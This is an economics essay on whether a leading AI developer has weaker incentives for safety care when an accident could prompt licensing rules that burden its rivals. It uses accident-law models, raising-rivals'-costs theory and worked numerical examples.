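# Incentives created when AI accidents strengthen the leading firm's position

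## The argument and its four premises

An accident with an AI system can lead a government to adopt new safety rules. If the leading developer can afford to comply and its rivals cannot, the rules protect the leader from competition. A leader that expects this has less reason to spend money or time preventing accidents.

Suppose the company with the strongest AI model releases a new version three months before its safety team has finished testing. Within weeks the model writes a computer worm that spreads to millions of machines and does $500 million of damage. The company loses $100 million in damages, repairs and departing customers. Legislators respond by banning anyone from offering a powerful model without a permit, which takes a year and a large compliance staff to get. The company can afford that, but its smaller rivals can't, and two of them close. Nobody at the company wanted the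 accident, but the company recovers part of its losses because the closed firms' customers have few other places to go.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses a similar hypothetical worm, which escapes from a developer's test environment, to illustrate when a developer might owe damages. The example ends with the damages and does not cover the later law on which the argument about incentives depends.

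### Why a firm takes too little care

In this field, care is the money or time a developer spends, before it releases or runs a system, to make an accident less likely. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm H, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes x + p(x)H. A firm that pays for all of the harm chooses that level because it bears the whole sum, while a firm that pays for only part of the harm spends less on care.

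Suppose the three months of testing in the imagined case would have cost $8 million and cut the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. The accident would do $500 million of harm, so the testing was worth $50 million to society. The company would lose only $100 million of that, so the testing was worth $10 million to the company. This is more than the $8 million cost, so a company thinking only of its own losses would still have done the testing. But it would have turned down an equally effective precaution that cost $11 million, even though that precaution would also have been worth $50 million to society.

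For ordinary reasons, the firm does not pay for all the harm it causes. Victims may not know whom to sue, or the damages may exceed everything the firm owns, making it "judgment-proof". Contracts also affect who bears the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies bear the cost of the bad advice. The supplier benefits from a safer model only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.

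Tsoy covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and competition affects the two differently. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition pushes developers to fix frequent failures, because customers notice them and switch to other firms. Preventing a rare disaster wins few customers, so a firm racing for market share tends to put that work off.

Liability is one way to make a firm bear the cost of the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the court sets. In the simple model, both rules lead firms to take the right amount of care, provided the court sets the negligence standard correctly. Strict liability does this by making the firm face the whole cost. Under negligence, a firm just below the standard owes full damages and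 a firm above it has spent extra money for nothing, so firms take exactly the care the standard requires.

Under strict liability a court needs to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also decide how much care was right and find out how much the firm took. Shavell notes that some behaviour, including research and development, is hard to write into a negligence standard, so negligence gives the firm little reason to spend on it. Much of AI safety is research and development. In the United States, van der Merwe and colleagues argue, developers already owe the public reasonable care; courts could apply strict liability to AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, but they rarely add to the list of such activities. A leader that meets the negligence standard and still has an accident owes no damages. Its loss is then limited to repairs, lost customers and perhaps fines,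 so a gain from new rules offsets a larger share of it.

Under regulation, an official sets a standard or requires a licence, and checks compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation suits a risk better: whether the authorities or the firms know more about it, whether the firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither is enough alone, since regulators know too little and firms sometimes escape suit or cannot pay, and that using both is generally better.

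In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but the standard exists from the start, regardless of what firms do. When an accident can lead to regulation, a firm's care also affects whether it will be regulated, so its attitude to regulation matters. In the *Introduction* to a volume on regulation and litigation, Kessler (2010) quotes an earlier review by Huber and Litan, who concluded that regulation and bad publicity generally gave firms much stronger reasons to improve safety than liability did. A firm that fears regulation has that extra reason to be careful, while a firm that would profit from regulation does not.

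### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. An accident makes new rules more likely.
2. Those rules raise the leading firm's profit.
3. The gain offsets a real part of the leader's own loss from the accident.
4. The leader foresees this and takes less care.

All four have to hold, and evidence for one does little for the others.

Political scientists call sudden disasters that push a problem up the agenda "focusing events". *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects differ a good deal. Public anger over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, in a debate that was already polarised. A list of laws that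 followed accidents is therefore weak support for the premise, which depends on how much an accident raises the chance of new rules. Better evidence would include accidents that led to no new laws, and would show whether the laws that did pass were coming anyway. If rules arrive at the same rate with or without accidents, the argument fails at its first premise.

Evidence that rules help the leader would be higher profit than it would have earned without them, probably alongside fewer rivals or newcomers. The American tobacco settlement of the late 1990s shows how this could happen, although it followed decades of harm rather than a single accident. According to Kessler's summary of an analysis by Hersch and Viscusi, the cigarette companies agreed to restrict their advertising and make payments tied to future sales, and new entrants had to make the payments too, though they had done nothing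 wrong and had no part in the negotiations. Hersch and Viscusi thought these terms might hold back competition, but that does not establish that they did.

Nuclear power is evidence against the second premise. After Three Mile Island and the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Trout writes, public and regulatory backlash badly damaged profits across the industry, and Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. Birkland's more modest verdict on Three Mile Island is compatible with this if the pressure came mainly from regulators and public opinion, and less from Congress. If a serious AI accident set off a similar reaction, the leader would have the most business to lose, and the second premise would be false for the accidents people worry about most.

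The premise does not require regulatory capture, which Carpenter describes in a ProMarket essay as regulation that consistently turns away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. A licensing law could serve the public well and still keep small firms out.

The gain can offset a real part of the loss only if the two are of comparable size. The loss includes damages, fines, repairs and lost customers. The gain is the extra profit under the new rules, multiplied by the probability that the accident leads to those rules. Studies of lawsuits, sales and share prices after accidents can help to measure the loss. The gain is harder to measure because it depends on what competition would have looked like without the rules. The premise would fail for practical purposes if the gain were worth only one or two percent of the loss. It would also fail if firms tended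 to lose their lead in the accident itself, because a licensing law protects whichever firm leads when it takes effect, and that may no longer be the firm that had the accident.

Foresight is the hardest premise to test. Internal documents that count future regulation as a benefit would be direct evidence. Without them, one could compare leaders that expected to gain from rules after an accident with similar firms that expected to suffer from them, and see which took more care. A law that suits the leader does not show that the leader foresaw it. Carpenter and Moss (2013) similarly argue in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that scholars of regulatory capture have often shown that regulation matches an industry's wishes, but seldom that capture explains the match. The public and the industry might simply want the same thing.

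There is also reason to doubt the premise for AI companies in particular. Trout describes technology founders as optimistic, overconfident and preoccupied with falling behind competitors. Managers who don't think about a rare disaster won't think about the rules that might follow it, so if they take far too little care, the prospect of regulation isn't the reason.

### Losing money and still taking less care

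Accidents are usually bad for the firms that have them, but that is not enough to refute the argument.

In the earlier example, the company can spend $8 million on testing that cuts the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. Suppose the accident would raise the chance of the licensing law by fifty points, and the law would be worth $60 million to the company in later profit. The expected gain of $30 million lowers the accident's expected net cost from $100 million to $70 million. The testing is then worth $7 million instead of $10 million, which is less than its price, so the company skips it. The accident would still leave the company $40 million worse off if the law passes and $100 million worse off if it doesn't.

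Insurance works in a similar way. Shavell explains that when an insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are, it typically covers only part of their losses so that they keep some reason to avoid accidents, though customers still take less care than they should.

Refuting the argument would require showing that the leader's loss is about as large as it would have been without the new rules, or that the difference is too small to change any decision. The second is plausible, because with these numbers the expected gain changes the company's decision only on precautions that cost between $7 million and $10 million. The company would take a $3 million precaution and reject a $20 million one with or without that gain.

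### Claims that resemble this one

A developer could deliberately cause an accident by switching off its own containment, hoping the damage would provoke a licensing law. That makes commercial sense only if the expected gain exceeds the whole loss. In the example, the company would lose $100 million to gain $30 million. The argument about care applies even at values like these, where sabotage would make no sense, and it does not assume that anyone intends harm.

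Lobbying after someone else's accident is also different, because it starts after the accident, which the firm's own care did not affect. Owners of other nuclear plants did something similar after Three Mile Island. Trout recounts that the industry set up its own inspection body, and that when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing information began to come out, the other owners pressed for a settlement. They were trying to protect their shared reputation. Skilful lobbying can make new rules more likely or more favourable to the lobbyist, and so support the first two premises, but a firm can lobby hard after a rival's disaster and still be scrupulous about its own products.

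The closest parallel is moral hazard in insurance, where people have less reason to take care once an insurer carries the risk. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied the American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths. No-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6 percent. No driver profits from a fatal crash, so the finding also supports the point that an offset can weaken care without making an accident attractive. But an insurer has money at stake, and it can charge careless customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. When new rules compensate the leading firm for an accident, its rivals and customers pay, and they can't charge it a premium in advance.

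Finally, a developer may cut safety to win a race. This pressure comes from competitors close behind or ahead, and it would exist even if accidents never changed a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how it can weaken a company's commitments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In the 2026 version, it said it could not follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection.

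An early release looks the same from outside whether the firm is racing its rivals or taking less care because an accident could protect it from them. But pressure to race is strongest when a firm's rivals are close, while protection from rivals is worth most to a firm that is already ahead. The two motives also call for different remedies. Rules that bind every firm relieve the pressure to race, and Anthropic favours outside review of all the relevant developers, with an effort to spare smaller ones unnecessary compliance costs. Without that effort, the same rules could favour the leader over smaller rivals and so give it less reason to prevent accidents.

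## How an expected gain changes spending on safety

In the worm example, the company could only accept or refuse one round of testing. A real developer has many possible precautions, from cheap automated checks to months of outside review, and chooses how far to go.

Shavell's standard model, in which spending x on care leaves a probability p(x) of an accident, already describes this choice and needs only one addition. An accident costs the firm its own loss, L, but it also raises the chance of new rules by q, and the rules would change the firm's future profit by G, so on average the accident returns qG to the firm. The firm therefore picks the x that minimises

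x + p(x)(L − qG)

while the best level for society still minimises x + p(x)H. The quantity L − qG is the firm's net loss from an accident. The extended formula is an illustration built from standard accident theory, and the figures below are hypothetical.

Shavell assumes that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, but by less with each extra dollar, because a sensible firm buys its most effective precautions first. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected net loss. An expected gain from rules shrinks the net loss, so the firm usually reaches that point at a lower level of spending. In this model, the gain never leads to more care.

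### A worked example

Suppose a leading developer would face a 20 percent chance of a serious accident if it spent nothing on safety, and each $69 million it spent would halve that chance. The chance of an accident is then p(x) = 0.2 exp(−0.01x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars. An accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $4 billion. It would also raise the chance of a licensing law by 50 percentage points. The law would raise rivals' costs and so add $4 billion to the developer's later profit. In Tsoy's model of competing firms, a firm's profit also rises with its rivals' costs, and it rises most when the firms' products are close substitutes.

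On this curve, each extra $1 million spent on safety removes about 1 percent of the remaining risk. The developer stops spending when 1 percent of the remaining risk, multiplied by its net loss from an accident, equals $1 million. The accident probability at that point is 1 divided by (0.01 × the net loss in millions of dollars), so a net loss of $4 billion gives 1/40, or 2.5 percent.

| | Net loss to the firm | Spending on care | Accident probability | Care plus expected harm |
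|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that bears all the harm (best for society) | $10 billion | $300 million | 1% | $400 million |
| Leader that expects no gain from rules | $4 billion | $208 million | 2.5% | $458 million |
| Leader that expects a $4 billion gain | $2 billion | $139 million | 5% | $639 million |
| Leader that expects a $7 billion gain | $0.5 billion | nothing | 20% | $2 billion |

The $4 billion gain cuts the leader's safety spending by a third, to $139 million, and doubles the chance of an accident. Even without the gain, society would be $58 million worse off than it could be, because the leader bears only $4 billion of the $10 billion harm. The expected gain adds another $181 million to that loss. At this lower level of spending, the leader is refusing precautions that would prevent about $5 of expected harm for every dollar they cost.

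Spending falls to zero once the gain reaches $7 billion, which leaves a net loss of $500 million. At that point the developer would still lose money from an accident, but even the first $1 million spent on care would prevent only $1 million of expected loss. The exact threshold depends on the curve, and a real developer would probably still take precautions that cost almost nothing.

The size of the effect also depends on the curve. On this curve, halving the net loss doubles the accident probability, as long as the firm spends anything on safety. For everyday errors, Tsoy uses a curve in which risk falls as a power of the amount of safety data, based on research into how language models improve with more training data. If doubling the data halves the risk, halving the net loss raises the accident probability by about 41 percent, and spending never reaches zero.

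So far the developer bears its $4 billion loss however careful it was, as it would under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that meets the standard of care owes no damages, but a gain from rules can still lead the developer to fall short of that standard. Suppose the court requires the ideal $300 million of care and the whole $4 billion consists of damages. Without the gain, the cheapest way to fall short is to spend $208 million on care and face $100 million in expected damages. That comes to $308 million, so the developer meets the standard. With the gain, falling short costs only $239 million, made up of $139 million of care and $100 million of expected net loss. Meeting the standard costs $280 million, which is the $300 million of care minus the $20 million expected from a 1 percent chance of an accident that returns $2 billion, so the developer chooses to be negligent.

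The gain can also affect how many systems the developer releases. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, developed the distinction between how carefully a firm acts and how much of a risky activity it carries on. Care and expected net losses together cost the leader $308 million per release without the gain and $239 million with it. If a system would earn $270 million before these costs, the leader would release it only if it expected the gain, although the release would cost society $639 million in care and expected harm. These figures apply to one release at a time, because a law can pass only once and a second accident would bring a smaller gain.

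### Why only the added chance counts

Suppose the licensing law has a 10 percent chance of passing without an accident and a 60 percent chance after one. The developer's expected profit from the law is then 0.1G + p(x)(0.6 − 0.1)G. Spending on care changes only the second term, so the first term doesn't affect how much the developer spends. The second term contains q, the difference between the two chances.

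If the law had a 90 percent chance of passing anyway and an accident raised that to 95 percent, q would be only 5 percentage points. The accident would return $200 million on average, and the leader would spend $203 million on care, $5 million less than if it expected no gain from the law.

When the rules are already in force, q is zero. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this case, with a regulator announcing minimum safety levels before a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm decide in turn how much to invest.

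An accident may also bring forward a law that would have passed later. If the law passes three years early, G is only the extra profit from those three years.

Some kinds of accident will raise the chance of rules more than others. Shavell notes that the basic results still hold when a firm chooses among several precautions and accidents vary in size, so the same reasoning applies to each risk separately. Suppose a leak of users' private conversations would cost the leader $1 billion and raise the chance of the law by 30 points. The expected return of $1.2 billion exceeds the loss, so the leader has no financial reason to prevent the leak. An industrial accident that cost it $8 billion and raised the chance by 50 points would still leave a net loss of $6 billion. The leader would therefore neglect to prevent accidents that alarm legislators but cost it little, and keep most of its precautions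 against those that could ruin it.

### Rivals that the rules would hurt

A smaller developer with the same costs and risks would lose $2 billion in profit under the licensing law, so its G is −$2 billion. An accident therefore costs it the original $4 billion plus an expected $1 billion from the law. It spends $230 million on care and has a 2 percent chance of an accident. If the law did not affect its profit, it would spend $208 million and have a 2.5 percent chance.

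The rival's extra care offsets only part of the leader's neglect. If neither firm's accident could affect the law, the chance of at least one accident would be about 4.9 percent. When an accident could lead to the new law, the chance is 6.9 percent. Even if the rival eliminated its own risk, the total would still be above 4.9 percent, because the leader alone now has a 5 percent chance of an accident.

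These figures assume that each firm ignores the other's accident risk when it decides how much to spend on safety. But the rival might have an accident that brings in the law first, which slightly lowers the gain the leader can expect from an accident of its own. Because the risks here are small, accounting for this would raise the leader's spending by only about $1 million. The effect would be larger in an industry with many accident-prone firms.

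In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer model firms that all stand to lose from new rules. Their example is drug companies that buy artificial DNA, which terrorists could use to make a weapon. The companies set the safety standard their suppliers must meet. Because they fear that a disaster could provoke regulation that shuts the industry down, they demand a stricter standard than they otherwise would.

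American nuclear power offers some support for this. Trout recounts that after Three Mile Island, the industry's own inspection body graded plants and relied mostly on peer pressure to improve them. According to research Trout cites, a constant threat of stricter government rules kept the system going. This evidence concerns the industry's joint effort and does not show how much any single operator spent because of the threat.

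Strict rules sometimes hurt an established firm rather than its smaller rivals. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, a supplier's expected liability for a disaster does not depend on how much it sells, so the burden is heavier for a small supplier. A stricter standard reduces that burden by making a disaster less likely. This makes room for newcomers, so an established supplier may prefer a lax standard that keeps them out. Engelhardt and Maurer illustrate this with a diagram but do not prove it formally. They add that the established artificial DNA firms, most of them American, proposed a lower security standard than a group of newcomers did. For a leader in that position, G from strict rules would be negative, so it would take more care to avoid accidents that might prompt them.

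### Sharing safety methods

A leader that expects to gain from the law also expects to gain from its rival's accidents. If the rival has one, the leader pays none of the damages, but the chance of the law still rises by 50 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion to the leader on average. Cutting the rival's accident risk by one percentage point therefore costs the leader $20 million in expectation.

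Suppose the leader has a testing method that would make each dollar of the rival's safety spending twice as effective. With it, the rival would cut its safety spending from $230 million to $150 million, and its accident risk would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society would save $80 million in safety spending and $100 million in expected harm. The leader would lose $20 million by giving the method away, not counting any competitive advantage the rival gained.

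Trout points out that much of the benefit of safety research goes to competitors who did not pay for it, so developers tend to do too little of it. A developer ordinarily ignores the benefit to its rivals. A leader that would profit from a rival's accident counts that benefit as a loss, which gives it a reason to prefer safety methods that work only on its own systems. The rival has the opposite incentive, because it would lose $1 billion on average if the leader's accident made the law more likely. It therefore gains $10 million from each percentage point it can cut from the leader's risk.

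The leader might still sell its safety method to the rival. The rival would save about $130 million in care and expected losses, and the leader would give up $20 million, so a price between those amounts would benefit both. But a buyer can't easily judge a safety method before seeing it, and Trout lists antitrust law and distrust between competitors among the obstacles to cooperation.

A shared reputation gives the leader a reason to help prevent accidents across the industry. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) mentions an E. coli outbreak that began at one American farm and caused a lasting fall in sales of bagged spinach across the industry. In the paper's model, identical firms decide whether to pay for a precaution that removes their accident risk. Every accident reduces every firm's business, and each further accident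 reduces it by more than the last. If the reputation effect is strong enough, all the firms pay for the precaution, and if it is very weak, none do. In between, some firms pay while others rely on them.

Such an effect can reverse the leader's decision in the example. Suppose a rival's accident would damage the leader's reputation and cost it $3 billion in lost business. Cutting the rival's risk by one point then saves the leader $30 million and reduces its expected gains from the law by $20 million, so it would share the method if doing so cost no more than $10 million in other ways. The saving and the reduction are equal when the reputational loss is $2 billion. Baniak and Grajzl cite research suggesting that firms in concentrated industries can use their market power to resist public pressure. If so, the reputational loss may be small where the leader is most dominant.

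Trout expects a catastrophe to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, and argues that developers will need ways to share information and police one another. Trout sees the beginnings of this in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but thinks it is very far from being able to do what the nuclear inspection body does. In deciding how much to contribute to such an association, the leading firm would have to weigh the harm that rivals' accidents could do to their shared reputation against what it could gain from those accidents.

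### If the assumptions fail

All these results depend on what the developer believes when it sets its budget. If it never thinks about the law, it spends $208 million, however large its gain turns out to be. If it expects to profit from a law that will actually hurt it, it still cuts its spending.

An overconfident developer that thinks its risk is half its true level would spend $139 million on safety without any gain from rules and $69 million with the $4 billion gain. Its true accident probability would rise from 5 percent to 10 percent, twice the increase for a developer that judged its risk correctly. Overconfidence is therefore the larger problem for a firm that gives no thought to regulation, but it also worsens the effect of the expected gain on a firm that does.

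The formula also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. After an accident, the leader in the example has a 50% chance of losing $4 billion and a 50% chance of breaking even because the law passes. A cautious firm would give more weight to the $4 billion loss and would usually spend more than $139 million to avoid it. It may also buy insurance. Shavell shows that an insurer that can observe how careful the firm is can cover the whole loss and still preserve the incentive to prevent accidents, by charging a premium that falls as care rises. The firm would then pay for its $4 billion risk through the premium but keep any gain from the law, so it would again spend close to $139 million.

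The founders Trout describes as preoccupied with falling behind competitors may instead take too little care to begin with. Their companies can also expect to gain less from a law passed after an accident, because they gain only if they survive.

The $4 billion gain depends on the government enforcing the licensing law against the leader's rivals. *Regulation Games Between Government and Competing Companies* models oil drilling as a game in which companies choose whether to obey safety rules and the government chooses whether to enforce them. If rivals could ignore a licensing law, G would be close to zero and would have almost no effect on the leader's care.

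The example assumes that the law itself neither benefits nor harms society. If the law made society $4 billion better off, an accident that raised the law's chance of passing by 50 percentage points would do a net $8 billion of harm instead of $10 billion. The ideal spending on care would fall from $300 million to $277 million, still about twice what the leader spends. The leader's $139 million would be ideal only if the law were worth $16 billion to society. Any part of the leader's gain that comes from rivals' lost business or higher prices for customers does not count towards that $16 billion.

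If the law is harmful, the ideal level of care rises. Engelhardt and Maurer find that even firms that fear a backlash then fall further short of the ideal, because each firm counts only its own lost profit, while customers also lose useful products. Suppose the licensing law would cost society $8 billion, including the rival's $2 billion. Fear of the law would lead the rival to raise its spending on care to $230 million, but the ideal would be $333 million, leaving a shortfall of $103 million. Without the prospect of the law, the shortfall would be $92 million.

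## When new rules raise the leading firm's profit

In the worked example, the licensing law added $4 billion to the leader's profit. But the leader has to comply with the law too, so it gains only if the law hurts its rivals enough to outweigh the leader's own compliance costs. The law can do this by raising the rivals' supply costs, which lets the leader charge more, or by causing some of them to close.

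### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) studies a market with one dominant firm and a "fringe" of competitors, each too small to affect the price. At any given price, the dominant firm's residual demand is the amount customers want to buy minus the amount the fringe is willing to sell. If a rule raises the fringe's cost of supplying each extra unit, the fringe sells less at that price. The dominant firm's residual demand then rises, so it can charge more for the same output.

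The rule raises the dominant firm's profit if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. The firm then earns more on each unit without changing its output, and adjusting output may raise its profit further.

Suppose a leading developer sells 40 million subscriptions at $40 a month and spends $20 a month serving each one, while many small rivals together sell 20 million. For every $1 increase in the price, customers cancel 1 million subscriptions and the rivals are willing to supply 1 million more. A new rule adds $10 a month to the rivals' cost of serving each subscriber. If the leader keeps its 40 million subscriptions, the price rises to $45 and customers cancel 5 million subscriptions, all of them with the rivals.

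The leader therefore gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its own cost per subscriber. If the rule adds $2, the leader's monthly profit rises from $800 million to $920 million. If the rule adds $10, as it does for the rivals, the leader's profit falls to about $610 million, even after the leader adjusts its output.

How much the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers respond to price. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) compares the two extremes. The price would rise by the full $10 if customers would buy 60 million subscriptions at any price, and not at all if they would all leave at any price above $40. An AI developer whose customers could easily switch to free downloadable models, or to foreign services the law didn't cover, would be close to the second extreme.

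Which rivals bear the cost also affects how much the leading firm gains. The market price depends on the cost of producing the most expensive units that customers still buy, so a rule raises the price when it burdens suppliers who are barely breaking even. These suppliers have little reason to fight the rule because they had little profit to lose. A rule that burdens only a low-cost rival may reduce that rival's profit without raising the price.

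Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman show that the rivals' profits can rise or fall, because their costs go up but the price may too.

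### Equal costs and fewer firms

A rule that imposes the same fixed cost on every firm can also help the leader. A fixed cost does not grow with sales. For example, a permit application or a basic compliance department costs much the same whether a firm has a thousand customers or a million. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from an equal rise in everyone's fixed costs if the rise drives out a competitor.

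Cournot competition, a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price depends on total output, can illustrate their result. Suppose each of n identical firms earns 144/(n+1)² before fixed costs. A monopolist then earns 36, two firms earn 16 each, and three firms earn 9 each. The table shows what happens as a rule raises each firm's fixed cost from its original level of 6.

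| Fixed cost per firm | Firms in the market | Profit per firm before fixed costs | Profit per firm after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no new rule) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 36 | 20 |

At a fixed cost of 6, a fourth firm would earn 5.76 before fixed costs, so it stays out. A rule that raises the fixed cost to 8 drives no firm out and lowers every firm's profit. At a cost of 9, a third firm could only break even, and Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm in that position leaves. The two remaining firms then net 7 each, more than double what they earned before the rule. At 14, they earn less than they did without the rule, and at 16, one of them leaves and the other has a monopoly.

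The regulatory gain, G, is therefore −2 if the rule raises the fixed cost to 8, and 4 if the cost rises to 9. A leader that expected the milder rule would take more care to avoid an accident, while one that expected the slightly harsher rule would take less. A leader unsure which rule to expect would gain on average if the harsher rule had more than a one in three chance.

The general condition is that profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, so each departure adds more to the survivors' profit than the one before. In the example, going from four firms to three adds 3.24, and going from three to two adds 7. Before the rule, no firm can net more than 3.24, because otherwise a fourth firm would have entered. If the rule raises the fixed cost just enough to drive out the third firm, the two remaining firms each net 7. Hviid and Olczak find that profits are convex in most standard models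 of competition among a few firms.

The leader can gain even if its own fixed costs rise more than its rivals' do. If the rule raised the rivals' fixed costs from 6 to 9 and one of them left, the leader's profit would rise as long as its own fixed cost stayed below 13. With two firms instead of three, the price rises from 3 to 4 above the cost of producing a unit, and total sales fall from 9 units to 8. Customers lose 8.5 and the firms together gain 5, so the rule makes society better off only if its safety benefits are worth more than 3.5.

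Since the three firms are identical, any of them could be the one that leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that when a firm deliberately raises everyone's costs, its rivals will infer that it plans to stay. That inference could drive a rival out even at a fixed cost of 8, because the rival would expect the others to expand. But a firm that has an accident hasn't chosen the rule, so its rivals have no such reason to expect it to stay. It may also have just paid heavy damages. At a fixed cost of 9, it would gain on average only if it had at least a 43 percent chance of staying in the market.

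*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models a market in which some firms are much more productive than others. In the model, a rule that raises fixed costs drives out the least productive firms, and the largest can gain enough of those firms' business to increase their own profit. But no firm supports a rule that raises only the cost of each unit.

The firms most likely to close are therefore the small ones, and their closure may add little to an AI leader's profit. The R Street Institute, an American advocacy group that favours free markets, lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the main companies in generative AI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites research finding that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. The cost of a compliance department wouldn't drive Google or Microsoft out of the market.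 If the leader keeps its prices down mainly because of rivals that size, a law that closes twenty start-ups would add little to its profit now, although the law might remove a future challenger.

### Standards, exemptions and delay

Some rules cost the leader almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard that the dominant firm already meets and its rivals do not. After an AI accident, legislators in a hurry might copy the leader's testing procedures because no other detailed model was available. The leader would then have little to change, while a rival with different but equally safe procedures would have to rebuild them. Legislators are less likely to copy the leader if the accident was its own, because its procedures have just failed in public. They might prefer to copy a rival's.

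A rule that exempts existing products also helps established firms, because it raises the cost of adding new products but not the cost of what the leader already sells. Salop and colleagues find that established firms can profit when a rule raises the cost of additional output by more than it raises their average cost. A newcomer has no exempt products, so it must cover the full cost of compliance before it can enter. An AI developer would soon lose this advantage if it had to replace its model every few months and each new model needed approval. Exemptions for small firms have the opposite effect, and some American state laws on AI apply only to the largest developers.

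A slow approval process can raise the profits of firms that already have permits, even if applying is free. Suppose that two of the three firms in the Cournot example have permits and the third must wait a year. Each of the two then earns 16 that year instead of 9, with no increase in its fixed costs. Drug approval can delay newcomers, and American airline regulators once kept them out altogether. But a leader in AI also has to wait for approval of its own new models. If it leads because it releases improvements sooner than its rivals, a year's delay gives them time to catch up.

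### Who wants the rules

The leader can gain in these ways without having asked for the rule. The economist George Stigler went further in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", arguing that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly to their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler with undermining the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures. They add that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the two.

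Stigler probably overstated his case. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman is less absolute and holds that a rule can make people safer and still weaken competition. His examples include the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit.

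Salop and colleagues suggest a modest test of whether the pursuit of profit explains a rule. If the rule could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs and increased the profits of the firms that supported it, the pursuit of those profits does not explain it. But a rule that could plausibly have done both may still have been adopted for other reasons.

Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how public concern and private profit can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It says such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. R Street uses the theory to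 argue for private governance over government rules, and does not measure who would bear the costs. Still, the theory fits the aftermath of an accident well, because public alarm can supply the moral case for a law, and the leading firm may then benefit without doing much lobbying itself.

Macedoni and Weinberger tested whether large firms support costly rules. Lobbyists in the United States must file reports on their activities, but the reports often leave the firm's position unclear. For example, a company may "support" a resolution meant to block an environmental rule. Macedoni and Weinberger classified a sample by hand and used it to train an algorithm, which was right about 86 percent of the time.

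An essay in ProMarket describes results from more than 20,000 reports. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than firms at the 25th. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed. It held after controlling for lobbying expenditure, research spending, and environmental and social ratings, which might have reflected other reasons to favour regulation.

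In 2009, for example, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, with costly testing and reporting requirements for every manufacturer. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand.

Not every large firm welcomes regulation. Among firms of similar size, those with more physical capital and debt were more likely to oppose stricter rules, especially if they couldn't easily repurpose their equipment. A leading AI developer has valuable software and expertise, which are easier to adapt, but it may also have large commitments to data centres. If a law stopped it from using those data centres for its most profitable models, it could lose far more than a compliance department would cost.

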